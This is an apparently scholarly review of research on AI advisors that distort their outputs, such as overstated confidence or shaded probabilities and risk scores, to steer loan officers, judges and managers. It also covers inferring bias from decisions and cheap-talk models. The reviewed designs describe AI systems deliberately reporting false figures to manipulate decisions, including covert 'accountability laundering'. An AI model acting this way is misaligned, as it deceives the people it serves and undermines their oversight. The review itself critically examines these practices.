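In the earlier example, the manager's prior estimate is 80 and the target is 100. If the manager consults the assistant half the time, and weights its estimate of 90 equally with the prior estimate and the recommendation, then k is 2 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.31. The advisor therefore recommends 100 + 20 + 3.1, or about 123. The decision is about 101.5 if the manager does not consult the assistant and about 97.7 if the manager does.

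The designer knows everything except whether the manager will consult the assistant. The correct recommendation is 120 without the consultation and 130 with it, because the advisor then has to make up for the assistant's low figure and for its own smaller share of the average. The best compromise lies between the two, so neither decision is exactly right. It is closer to 120 because the recommendation carries half of the total weight without the consultation and only a third with it, so an error in the recommendation affects the decision more when the manager has not consulted the assistant.

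This leftover error disappears if the manager never consults the assistant or always does, and in this example it is largest when the manager consults the assistant 60% of the time. The manager's prior estimate adds nothing to the error, however wrong it is, because it enters every decision and the advisor can cancel it completely. More trust in the assistant always makes the error larger, but it does not always call for a larger adjustment. Once the assistant dominates the decision, the advisor gains little by adjusting the recommendation to offset it and does better to tailor the recommendation to the occasions when the manager has not consulted the assistant.

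Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simpler version of this policy in an online game. Sixty-nine participants, playing for a university course assignment, acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They made a first forecast, saw advice labelled as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and then made a final forecast. The researchers had written all the advice beforehand. When participants saw figures from both AI sources, they gave their own first forecast a weight of 0.35 in the final one, the city's system 0.37 and the personal assistant 0.28.

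In some rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the assistant's figure. They saw the figure in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and in 25% of rounds with a ten-character code. Across the ten rounds that required a code, twenty participants never saw the figure and three saw it every time. A designer who assumed that everyone is equally likely to consult the assistant would therefore misjudge most people.

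In the last part of the game, the city's system sometimes gave a figure that was as far from the true outcome as the assistant's, but on the opposite side. A person who averaged the two would have been exactly right. The average error was 24.9 with this counteracting advice and 30.3 with unadjusted advice, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from an improvement of 15.4 to a worsening of 4.5, and the experiment was too small to show that counteraction helps. The error stayed well above zero because participants kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast, and the policy did not allow for this. The researchers set the advice using the true outcome, which a real advisor can only estimate.

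### Overstated confidence

An early experiment with this approach kept the AI's recommended answers and changed only how confident it appeared. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), members of the public did four kinds of yes-or-no task: dating paintings, recognising American cities in photographs, detecting sarcasm in online comments and guessing incomes from census data. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a single sliding scale, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then revise their response. The AI's advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time, and its stated confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

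People changed their answers only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues used several thousand of these responses to train one model to predict whether a person would change their answer and another to predict by how much. They then searched for the adjustment to the AI's stated confidence that would produce the best final answers in simulations with these models. The result made the AI appear more certain than it was and showed noticeable confidence even for its low-confidence advice.

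The researchers then recruited 50 new participants for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the restated confidence. Accuracy improved more with the restated version on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from both countries.

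Overstated confidence probably helped mainly because it made people listen more to an advisor that was much better than they were. On the painting task, the AI's advice was right 90% of the time, while people alone were right 64% of the time. In a further test on that task, the researchers showed some participants the same high confidence for every question, which removed all information about when the AI was unsure. Accuracy rose about as much as it did with the carefully fitted version.

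Overstating an advisor's confidence can do harm when the advisor is weaker. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) also asked people to recognise cities, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%. Advice raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 points when the displayed confidence matched the AI's accuracy, but by only 7.2 points when it was overstated and 6.5 points when it was understated. People who saw overstated confidence accepted more of the wrong answers. The experiment used a fixed overstatement that was not fitted to how people respond, so the result is stronger evidence against careless exaggeration than against correction in general.

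Overstated confidence may also affect how people judge later cases. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own judgment moved toward the confidence the AI displayed, and that the change could persist after the AI was gone. Telling people immediately whether their decisions were correct weakened the effect. An advisor that exaggerates its confidence to get people to heed its advice could therefore leave them too confident in their own judgment.

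### Plans that people follow only in part

Overriding advice causes a different problem when one decision leads to another. A doctor may follow a recommendation to start a treatment and then override the one about how to continue it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) show in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* that the best plan for someone who follows all of it can be bad advice for someone who follows only part of it.

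In their model, a person follows each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise keeps to their current practice. In one example, current practice is worth 0.50, and the recommended plan is worth 0.55 to someone who always follows it. The plan goes through a stage that current practice avoids, such as a treatment new to the doctor, and old habits at that stage lead to a very bad result. For a person who follows half of the recommendations, the plan is worth only 0.275, just over half the value of current practice. The plan does worse than current practice for anyone who follows fewer than 95% of the recommendations.

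Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose an algorithm that chooses the best recommendation given that the person will revert to current practice a known share of the time. In their model, these adherence-aware recommendations never do worse than current practice, because the algorithm can always recommend current practice itself.

In a standard problem about when to repair a machine, advice that didn't account for the operator's overrides lost up to 13.34% of the achievable return when the operator's habit was never to repair. Accounting for overrides made no difference if the operator followed at least 88% of the recommendations. When decisions are independent, as when a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients, the best recommendation for each patient is the same however often the doctor follows it.

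Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also describe a field example from Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended box sizes. Workers sometimes chose a different box, in some cases because they could fold or squash items that the algorithm treated as rigid. Sun and colleagues changed the recommendation for orders where a worker was more likely than not to override it. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

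Advice can offset a known bias without stating anything false. The 0.94 in the loan officer example is a false estimate of the applicant's chance of repaying, but a recommendation to keep to the familiar treatment can be the best available advice for a doctor who would handle the new one badly.

### When the estimate of the bias is wrong

Too strong a correction can create errors that uncorrected advice would avoid. Suppose the bank believes its officer has a γ of 0.5, but the true value is 0.7. An applicant with a 0.7 chance of repaying falls below the bank's threshold of 0.75. If the algorithm reported 0.7, the officer would treat it as 0.64 and correctly refuse the loan. The corrected report is 0.84, which the officer treats as 0.77 and so approves a loan that the bank should refuse.

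The same difficulty arises with the weight a manager gives to advice. The advisor who recommends 120 to the manager with a prior estimate of 80 assumes that the manager weights the advice and the prior equally. A manager who gave the advice three times as much weight as the prior would end at 110. An honest recommendation of 100 would have taken that manager to 95, so the correction doubles the error from 5 to 10.

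Both examples involve one person with a fixed habit. Designers are more likely to estimate an average over many people, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did, and apply it to individuals who differ. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that practical use would require an accurate model of how people behave, and they suggest that designers allow for errors in that model. This would usually mean correcting by less than the best estimate implies when the estimate is uncertain and overcorrecting would be harmful.

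### When the person notices

People can learn to adjust for an AI's overstated or understated confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 participants to judge whether an AI was right, with its displayed confidence as the only useful cue. Each participant made 50 judgments and learned after each one whether it was correct. Between the first and last ten rounds, participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 87% in the group that saw overstated confidence and from 62% to 88% in the group that saw understated confidence. The researchers modelled this learning with the same log-odds function that Xu and Dean use, but let its parameters change after every round.

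Participants had much more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Even then, their average accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, though 44% of them never really learned the pattern. Shifting or stretching the figures in a consistent direction, as the corrections for the loan officer do, is the kind of distortion that people learn to undo.

The experiment made learning easy, but a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never learns what would have happened to the applicants they refused. Adjusted recommendations should therefore stay effective longest where outcomes arrive late or not at all. People in these settings also have the least chance to correct their own misreading, so the adjustment can help them most, but they are the least able to discover it.

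People who discover the adjustment may stop following the advice. In the experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues with the 70% accurate AI, only 26% of participants who saw overstated confidence recognised it as such. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the overstatement and gave them feedback on each answer, and 74% recognised it. These participants accepted wrong advice less often, but they also trusted the AI less and rejected more of its correct advice. Their results were no better overall. The designer faces a harder problem when people go further and change their response because they suspect the designer's motives. Such suspicion limits how much the advisor can communicate at all.

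Advice that openly leans against a person's bias can also reduce their trust in the advisor. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports randomized trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from versions of GPT-4o that had different political leanings. People with a partisan assistant performed better and showed less bias in their evaluations than people with a neutral one, and the benefit was larger when the assistant held opposing views. But they undervalued the partisan assistants and overvalued the neutral ones. If people can choose their own advisor, many may not choose the one that best corrects their bias.

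### Whether a helpful false number is deception

Even a correction that works perfectly gives the user a figure that the designer knows is untrue. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that "in our experiments, the AI can mislead the user", and say that such methods are not currently suitable for practical use. They present their work as a demonstration that designers need to study how people respond to advice.

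One defence is that honesty should be judged by what the person ends up believing. By that standard, showing the loan officer the false 0.94 is better than showing the true 0.8. Vodrahalli and colleagues make a milder version of this argument when they describe the adjusted confidence as a nudge that helps people fully absorb a number they otherwise would not. The argument is somewhat persuasive where the only problem is that people misread probabilities.

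But people other than the intended reader may see an adjusted number. The officer may write 0.94 in the file, where an auditor who reads probabilities correctly will take it as the actual estimate. In the example of the lenient judge, a woman and a man who should receive the same decision would have scores of 0.27 and 0.64 on record. Both could reasonably object, and neither agreed to have a false score recorded so that a judge would make fewer mistakes.

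Consent from the decision-maker would answer part of the objection. A bank could tell its officers that the displayed figures include an adjustment for the way people read probabilities, and show the original estimate to anyone who asks. Officers who misread probabilities without meaning to might welcome this. Some would start converting the figures back, and the results from Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that others would lose trust. However, their participants heard that the AI was overconfident, which sounds like a defect. Officers might react better to an adjustment they had agreed to.

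A designer can also avoid reporting a false number. For a yes-or-no decision, the advisor can recommend approving the loan and give the true 0.8 as evidence. This gives up some control, because an officer who acts on 0.67 may still refuse. But Albright's evidence from Kentucky suggests that a recommendation alone can change decisions, even when the decision-maker already knew the prediction behind it.

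The defence based on true beliefs fails when the designer's target is something other than the truth. Liu and Sinchaisri's formula works for any target, and they note that the target may reflect an institution's own objective. A bank can use the formula to get officers to approve more loans than they would if fully informed. Xu and Dean worry about "accountability laundering", in which an algorithm's owners describe it as an aid but secretly design it to control decisions. The human judges would keep the final say and take the blame for the decisions the designer wanted.

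## Telling a bias from private knowledge or different values

To correct for the way its loan officer reads probabilities, a bank must first learn the officer's decision function, usually from records of past decisions. These records can show how the officer responds to recommendations, but they are much weaker evidence of why the officer responds that way.

### Estimating a decision function from past cases

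Suppose two loan applicants look alike to the officer because they match on every fact the officer considers. The algorithm draws on more of their records and recommends 0.5 for one and 0.8 for the other. The officer then acts as if their chances of repaying were 0.6 and 0.75. In odds, a recommendation of 1 to 1 led to 1.5 to 1, and a recommendation of 4 to 1 led to 3 to 1. Putting these into the log-odds function gives two equations:

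1.5 = δ × 1^γ

3 = δ × 4^γ

Since 1 to any power is 1, the elevation δ is 1.5. That leaves 4^γ = 2, so the curvature γ is 0.5. To make this officer act on a true chance of 0.8, the algorithm would have to report odds of (4 ÷ 1.5)², or about 7 to 1, a probability of about 0.88.

One case would not have been enough, because a decision of 0.75 after a recommendation of 0.8 also fits an officer with a curvature of 1 and an elevation of 0.75, who is slightly harsh on everyone. The two possibilities call for different corrections. For an applicant with a true chance of 0.5, the algorithm should report 0.31 if the curvature is 0.5 and the elevation 1.5, but 0.57 if the curvature is 1 and the elevation 0.75.

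Xu and Dean give a general condition for learning the function. The facts the officer sees must vary enough across past cases to separate their effects. If every self-employed applicant in the file is also young, nobody can tell which of the two facts the officer responds to. The recommendations must also vary in a way those visible facts do not explain. For the log-odds function, one pair of applicants with the same visible facts but different recommendations is enough to meet this second requirement.

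A designer could create such pairs by adding random errors to some recommendations, but this would harm the applicants concerned. Xu and Dean show that it may be unnecessary, because an algorithm that uses facts the officer ignores will, without added errors, give different scores to people who look alike to the officer. If the officer looks only at gender, two women with different credit scores provide the variation. A bank could therefore use years of truthful advice to learn how to steer its officers, and they would have no sign that it was doing so.

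The result assumes ideal data. Real officers are inconsistent, so a bank would have to fit a curve through many cases, and its files may record only whether the officer approved each loan. The two applicants also match only in the bank's records, and the officer may have private information about them. An officer who reads every probability correctly would make the same two decisions if good news about one applicant multiplied the odds by 1.5 and bad news about the other multiplied them by 0.75. Over many cases, news that varies from applicant to applicant would tend to cancel out, but knowledge that favours a whole group of applicants would not.

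### What an elevation of 1.5 could mean

Suppose the bank has plenty of data and finds an elevation of 1.5 for applicants from one neighbourhood. The officer may be mistakenly raising the odds because shops there have long leases, when the algorithm's score already includes lease length. Lower scores would cancel the double counting, and the officer would probably welcome the help.

The officer may instead believe that the neighbourhood deserves more credit and accept that more loans will default. Xu and Dean use the same elevation parameter for such deliberate preferences, as when a loan officer believes that "women should get more loans". Lowering the scores would then undo a considered choice. If the bank objects to that choice, it can set a lending rule, change how it pays the officer or take over the decision, all of which the officer can see and contest.

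A third possibility is that the officer knows a large employer is about to open nearby, which is not yet in the algorithm's data. Lower scores would cancel the effect of that knowledge on the officer's decisions. The bank should ask the officer for such information and add it to the data.

In yes-or-no decisions, a mistaken officer and a lenient one can behave identically. An officer who multiplies all odds by 1.5 and applies the bank's threshold of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, approves everyone whose true odds are above 2 to 1. An officer who reads the odds correctly but prefers to lend above a probability of two thirds approves the same people.

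Repayment records can help identify private knowledge. If a loan officer's borrowers repay more often than the algorithm predicted, the officer probably knew something the algorithm didn't. If they repay about as often as predicted, the officer could be mistaken or lenient, and more repayment data won't distinguish the two.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result for an AI system that watches someone choose repeatedly between options with unknown success rates. Suppose a person mistakes a fifth of all failures for successes, so an option that works half the time seems to work 60% of the time. That person's choices will follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose option actually works 60% of the time. An observer who sees the choices but not the results can tell the two people apart no better than by guessing.

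Biechy and colleagues show that an observer who can interfere with the results of a person's choices may be better able to identify a bias. If the observer makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person gives it up, while a person with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against an existing belief, tends to keep choosing it. The method does not reveal every bias. For example, someone who sometimes overlooks successes but always notices failures would respond to forced failures as an unbiased person would. Interfering with results is also not always possible, since a bank cannot make borrowers default to test its loan officers. A designer can still learn something about a person by choosing which signals to send.

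### Testing judges for prediction mistakes

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) develops a test that can rule out both private knowledge and many differences in values as explanations for a judge's decisions. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes using this test on bail judges, who must predict whether a defendant will miss court.

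Suppose a judge jails everyone whose chance of missing court, given all she knows, is above her threshold. In any group of defendants, those she releases should then miss court at a rate no higher than the threshold, and those she jails would have missed court at a rate at least that high. So no group she releases should miss court at a higher rate than any group she jails would have. The test relies on this result, which holds whatever her threshold is and whatever private information she has.

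To apply the test, the researchers first set the restriction on preferences by deciding which facts may affect the judge's threshold. They might allow her to be more lenient with young defendants, or to treat Black and white defendants differently. All other facts, such as a record of missed court dates, may affect only her estimate of the risk.

Next, they take defendants who match on the permitted facts, such as race and age group, and sort them into ten bands by predicted risk. The predictions come from a model they trained on defendants released by other judges.

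They then need to know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Near-random assignment of cases helps, as in the mid-Atlantic study, because it gives judges who work the same courtroom and shift similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 80 of 100 defendants in a low-risk band, and 4 of them miss court. The most lenient judges release 95 of 100 similar defendants, and 5 miss court. Even if the 5 they jailed would all have missed court too, the total would be 10 in 100. The strict judge's released defendants account for 4 of those 10, so at most 6 of the 20 she jailed, or 30%, would have missed court.

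Finally, they compare the bands. Suppose the same judge releases half of the defendants in a high-risk band, and 40% of those released miss court. Her threshold would have to be at least 40% to justify these releases but at most 30% to justify jailing the low-risk defendants. No threshold meets both conditions, so she must be ranking defendants wrongly.

Rambachan and Ludwig tested the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, each with at least 5,000 cases. After a correction for the false alarms that come from testing many judges, 20% of the judges failed when race and age could affect the threshold, and 32% failed when race and whether the charge was a felony could affect it. Without the correction, the figures were 48% and 56%.

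The finding that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic prediction mistakes refers to 5 of the city's 25 busiest judges, before the state reformed its bail law in 2019. The figure is a minimum for that group because the test can miss some mistakes. At least 20% still failed the test when it allowed each judge to give separate weights to missed court dates, nonviolent crime and violent crime, so the result does not depend on judges caring only about missed court dates.

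The judges who failed mostly reacted too little to differences in risk. They treated the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were, as the loan officer with a curvature of 0.5 does with applicants. The largest errors all involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest risk bands, and every judge passed when the researchers tested only the six middle bands. Corrected advice could therefore help most in cases where an algorithm's prediction is clearest.

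### What fails without the restriction

If every recorded fact may affect the threshold, the judge in the example can easily defend her decisions. She could have a threshold of 25% for defendants in the low-risk band and 45% for those in the high-risk band, perhaps because she sympathises with people who have long records because of difficult lives. Rambachan proves that such thresholds can explain any pattern of decisions, as long as the jailed defendants could have been at least as risky as released defendants with the same recorded facts. Detecting a bias also requires the limits on how jailed defendants would have behaved. Without them, everyone the judge jailed might have been certain to miss court, and she might have known it.

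A judge can also fail the test because the restriction is wrong. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which are missing from the data. A single parent may be more likely to miss a hearing, and a judge may be especially reluctant to jail one. A judge who releases such parents knowing the risk could appear to be making prediction mistakes.

Rambachan suggests that researchers can defend a restriction by following earlier studies, by appealing to laws or social norms about what should not influence a decision, or by showing that the result holds under several restrictions. Rambachan and Ludwig rely mainly on the last method. If researchers defend the restriction by appealing to a law, a judge who fails the test has either predicted badly or valued something that judges must legally ignore.

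Other methods need strong assumptions too. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination (the use of race as a clue to risk) among New York judges, but they had to model the information judges receive to separate the two. In *Using a Special Regressor to Identify Type I and Type II Error*, Kanaya and Taylor (2025) estimate how often courts make mistakes that nobody observes. They have to assume that a certain factor has no direct influence, and when that assumption is doubtful, they can only set upper or lower limits on these rates.

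### Why behaviour alone is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that inferring a person's goals from their behaviour always requires an assumption from outside the data. It describes a person as a combination of goals and a planner, the process that turns the goals into behaviour, including any errors it makes. For any behaviour and any goals, some planner would produce that behaviour from those goals, because a planner can ignore the goals and produce the behaviour anyway. More observation does not help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

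A loan officer who turns down too many good applicants may want profits and misread probabilities. The same decisions also fit an officer who wants to make exactly these decisions and never errs, one who has no goals and acts out of habit, and one who wants to lose the bank's money but always does the opposite of what would achieve it.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goals and the planner. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The odd explanations, such as the one in which the officer acts out of habit, add very little to that description, so they are among the simplest available.

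Every explanation also has an opposite, in which the goals are reversed and the planner works against them. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so an observer who finds the right explanation still can't use simplicity to choose it over its opposite. These results hold for any reasonable programming language, though someone could invent one that gives a favoured explanation a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the odd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation.

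They illustrate the difficulty with a game of poker. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the one hand that beats hers. Watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards would help, but only if the observer assumes that she then pursues her goals sensibly.

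Some of these explanations can still be more believable than others, despite the theorem. Because people often agree about when someone else has made a mistake, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. A designer who attributes an officer's overrides to bias makes the same kind of assumptions. The designer has to state and defend them because they cannot be inferred from the data.

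### Adding assumptions

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested some possible assumptions on simulated agents that moved around a grid with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. They assumed that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks. This still allows the mirror-image explanation, so they also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its goals in some of the tasks. A neural network could then learn how the agent planned and infer its goals from that. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit.

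A bank could apply the idea of known goals more simply by giving its officers files on old loans and paying them for accurate estimates of the chance of repayment. Everyone knows the goal of that exercise, so a curvature of 0.5 would be a misreading of probabilities. If an officer showed an elevation of 1.5 at work but 1 in the exercise, the difference would probably come from values, or from knowledge that the files left out. This inference assumes that officers misread probabilities in the same way in both settings, but Shah and colleagues warn that people's biases may differ between tasks.

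Modelling a person's errors can help an observer infer what that person wants. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes an early method for inferring preferences, false beliefs and biases together, and notes that a few actions often fit more than one set of preferences. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), an observer with the right model of how someone is irrational gets extra information about their goals from that irrationality. Wrongly assuming that someone is rational can be worse than learning nothing from their behaviour.

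### Asking the decision-maker

Xu and Dean suggest that an algorithm could ask for the decision-maker's private information before making its recommendation. Written reasons can also reveal this information. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined judges' explanations in Harris County, Texas, for cases that looked similar in the data but ended differently. Some of the apparent inconsistencies came from errors in the court forms. Others came from facts the judges knew but the database lacked, such as crimes in other counties or how violent an assault had been. A designer who treated these decisions as biased would have trained the advisor to correct judges where its own data was wrong or incomplete.

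People can also say what they value, but their statements may be biased too. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) considers this problem in training language models on human feedback. It assumes that people have true preferences, but that effects such as framing and anchoring can distort the preferences they express. If this is right, a designer who takes every answer literally will copy some errors, but discounting particular answers requires a reason for choosing them.

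Another approach is to ask people to judge their own past decisions, since a bias is an error by their own standards. The bank could show its officer a probability they had misread and ask whether they stand by the decision.

People's judgments of themselves can shift. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Other research has found that the order of questions can change how people describe their values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. A bank could therefore get the answer it wants through the way it asks the question. It would get better evidence if it presented the case for both sides, asked again some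 weeks later, and treated as biases only the habits that the officer rejected both times.

### Who may call a decision biased

The decision-maker's considered judgment is the best evidence of whether a decision reflected a bias, but it does not determine whether the decision was acceptable. If a loan manager defends favouring applicants of his own racial group, those he rejects can still object that he is discriminating against them.

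The law may set a standard that the decision-maker does not share, and it varies from place to place. In the jurisdiction studied in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018), bail judges may consider the risk that a defendant will miss court but not the risk of a new crime. Imai and colleagues note that some other jurisdictions direct judges to consider both. Suppose a judge sets bail for a defendant who is sure to attend court but likely to commit another crime. That decision would break the rules in the first jurisdiction but follow them in the others, even if the judge's prediction and values were the same. If the prediction is correct, the judge is not biased in either place, and an appeal court can openly rule the decision unlawful where it breaks the rules.

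The designer is the least entitled to decide what counts as a bias, because the designer can use that label to justify adjusting the advice instead of arguing for a different policy. A bank is entitled to set its lending policy and expect officers to follow it, but an officer who disagrees with the policy is not necessarily mistaken about the facts.

Theoretical work often does not address this problem. Xu, for example, assumes that everyone knows the decision-maker's preferences and the quality of their private information, and leaves estimating the two separately to future research. A designer who cannot yet separate them can report the true estimate and ask for a reason when the decision-maker overrides it. This leaves some mistakes uncorrected, but it preserves useful private knowledge and reveals disagreements about values.

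## When the decision-maker allows for the advisor's aims

If a loan officer disagrees with the bank's lending policy and reverses the adjustments in the bank's figures, the bank can respond by making larger adjustments. Economists have studied such contests for more than forty years, mostly with human experts as the advisors. Their main result is that advice becomes vaguer as the two sides' objectives diverge.

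### Shading and undoing

Xu and Dean illustrate the contest with a game in which an algorithm and a judge take turns changing their rules. The judge reads probabilities correctly but is more lenient than the designer, so in the log-odds function γ is 1 and δ is above 1. If δ is 2, a judge who knew the facts would want twice the odds the designer wants. For a defendant whose true value is 0.5, on a scale where higher is more favourable, the designer wants a decision of 0.5 and the judge wants 0.67.

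| Turn | Who changes their rule | Reported value | Judge multiplies the odds by | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge | 0.50 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Algorithm | 0.33 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Judge | 0.33 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Algorithm | 0.20 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Judge | 0.20 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 6 | Algorithm | 0.11 | 8 | 0.50 |

At turn 1 the algorithm must report the true odds, and the judge doubles them. The algorithm then reports half the true odds, which cancels the doubling. By turn 3 the judge has worked this out, and doubles the reported odds once to recover the true odds and again to reach the judge's preferred decision. The algorithm then reports a quarter of the true odds, and so on, with whichever side moved last getting its preferred decision.

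The reports shrink toward zero. After the algorithm's tenth change, a defendant with a true value of 0.5 gets a report of 0.001, and one with a true value of 0.9 gets 0.009. A judge who could read every decimal place could still recover the true values, but a screen that shows two decimals would display 0.00 and 0.01. In the limit, the algorithm reports zero for everyone except defendants whose true value is 1.

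Xu and Dean assume that both sides look only one turn ahead. A designer who foresaw the escalation might not start it. But whenever the judge can work out the exact truth from a report, the judge can also act on it, so the designer always has a reason to change the code.

### Messages that cost nothing and prove nothing

Xu and Dean look for an equilibrium in this contest, a pair of rules for sending messages and making decisions such that neither side would gain by changing only its own rule. They adapt the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which an informed party sends a message to another party, who then makes a decision that affects both. Economists call this cheap talk because sending a message is free and the receiver cannot check it.

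Suppose a bank's algorithm can calculate exactly how much each applicant can safely borrow. This amount is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1 million, and the loan officer knows only that range. The bank wants the loan to equal the safe amount. The officer, whose pay depends on the volume of lending, wants to lend $100,000 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the loan and the amount that side wants. In the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, Mark Dean (2017) solves the same problem for a gap of any size between the two sides' preferred amounts.

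Reporting exact figures cannot be an equilibrium. If the officer believed the figures and added 0.1 to each, the bank would do better to have the algorithm report 0.1 less than the truth.

Now suppose the algorithm sends only "low" or "high", depending on whether the safe amount is below or above some split, t. An officer who hears "low" knows the safe amount is between 0 and t, with an average of t/2, and lends t/2 + 0.1. An officer who hears "high" lends (1 + t)/2 + 0.1.

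The bank must have no wish to swap the messages. When the safe amount is exactly t, it must therefore be indifferent between the two loans, so t has to lie halfway between them:

t − (t/2 + 0.1) = ((1 + t)/2 + 0.1) − t

This gives t = 0.7. The officer lends 0.45 after "low" and 0.95 after "high", and both loans are 0.25 away from 0.7.

A split in the middle, with t at 0.5, would not work. The loans would be 0.35 and 0.85. For an applicant who could safely borrow 0.55, the bank would prefer the loan of 0.35, so it would want the algorithm to send "low" even though the rule requires "high". The officer would soon stop taking "low" to mean below 0.5.

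In the equilibrium, "low" covers 70% of the range and "high" only 30%. The bank prefers smaller loans than the officer does, so the officer has reason to doubt "low", which therefore has to be vague. "High" can be more precise because it goes against the bank's interest. The choice of words doesn't matter, as long as both sides know what they stand for. Dean remarks that the names of football teams would do.

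### How the gap limits the advice

The same indifference condition applies at every split when there are more than two messages. Dean shows that each interval must be shorter than the one below it by four times the gap. With a gap of 0.1, three intervals would have lengths of L, L − 0.4 and L − 0.8. These must add up to 1, so L would be about 0.73 and the top interval would have a negative length. This bank and this officer can therefore use at most two messages.

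If the gap is d, the upper of two intervals has a length of (1 − 4d)/2. This falls to zero when d reaches 0.25. At that gap or any larger one the algorithm can convey nothing, and the officer lends the same amount to everyone. In general, an equilibrium with N messages exists only if

2 × d × N × (N − 1) < 1

A gap of 0.01 allows at most seven messages, a gap of 0.04 four, and a gap of 0.08 three. The largest possible number of messages never rises as the gap grows. Xu and Dean mistakenly state in one sentence that it never falls, though their next sentence implies the correct relationship.

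At every gap, there is also an equilibrium in which the officer ignores the algorithm. The algorithm might as well send noise if the officer isn't listening, and the officer has no reason to listen to noise. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) gives an argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for expecting the more informative outcome when one exists. An officer who learned nothing would lend 0.6 to everyone. For an applicant who can safely borrow 1, the bank would rather reveal the truth and see a loan of 1.1, and the officer has no reason to doubt an admission that gives up so much of the bank's influence. The uninformative equilibrium would therefore probably not last. With the two messages in use, the same applicant gets 0.95, and the bank gains nothing by revealing more.

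Both sides also prefer the informative equilibrium. Moving from no advice to two messages cuts the officer's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031 and the bank's from 0.093 to 0.041. The bank's loss would fall to 0.01 if the officer could trust exact figures, so the bank is worse off because it is tempted to shade them. It would benefit from committing in advance to an honest rule. Even the officer would do better to hand the decision to the bank than to rely on two vague messages.

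*Algorithmic Social Engineering* (Cowgill and Stevenson, 2020) applies this reasoning to designers who adjust predictions to bring about a social outcome. The adjustment removes information from the predictions and can lead decision-makers to ignore them. Suppose a designer lowers the risk scores of young defendants so that judges will jail fewer of them. A judge who knows about the policy and disagrees with it will discount those scores, and may then give too little weight to a low score that is accurate. Cowgill and Stevenson recommend keeping predictions separate from preferences.

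Some adjustments avoid this problem. *Online Appendix to Algorithmic Social Engineering* considers a tool trained on arrests in a place where police are more likely to arrest offenders from one group than from another. Correcting the tool's scores for that difference makes them more accurate, so judges can benefit whatever their preferences.

### Language models and learning algorithms as advisors

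Real algorithms may not be perfectly strategic, as Crawford and Sobel assume the advisor is. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the advisor's role. In this version, the advisor wanted a higher decision than the decision-maker did. Each model saw the true value, the size of the gap and the payoff rule, then wrote a short message.

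The models mostly reported the true value plus the gap, rather than vague intervals. With a gap of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A decision-maker who knows the gap can subtract it, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. For gaps above zero, the messages carried 82% to 96% of the information about the true value, whereas the most informative equilibrium would have allowed only 18% to 53%. These figures exclude one model that often broke the required format. People in earlier laboratory experiments also tended to reveal more than the theory predicts.

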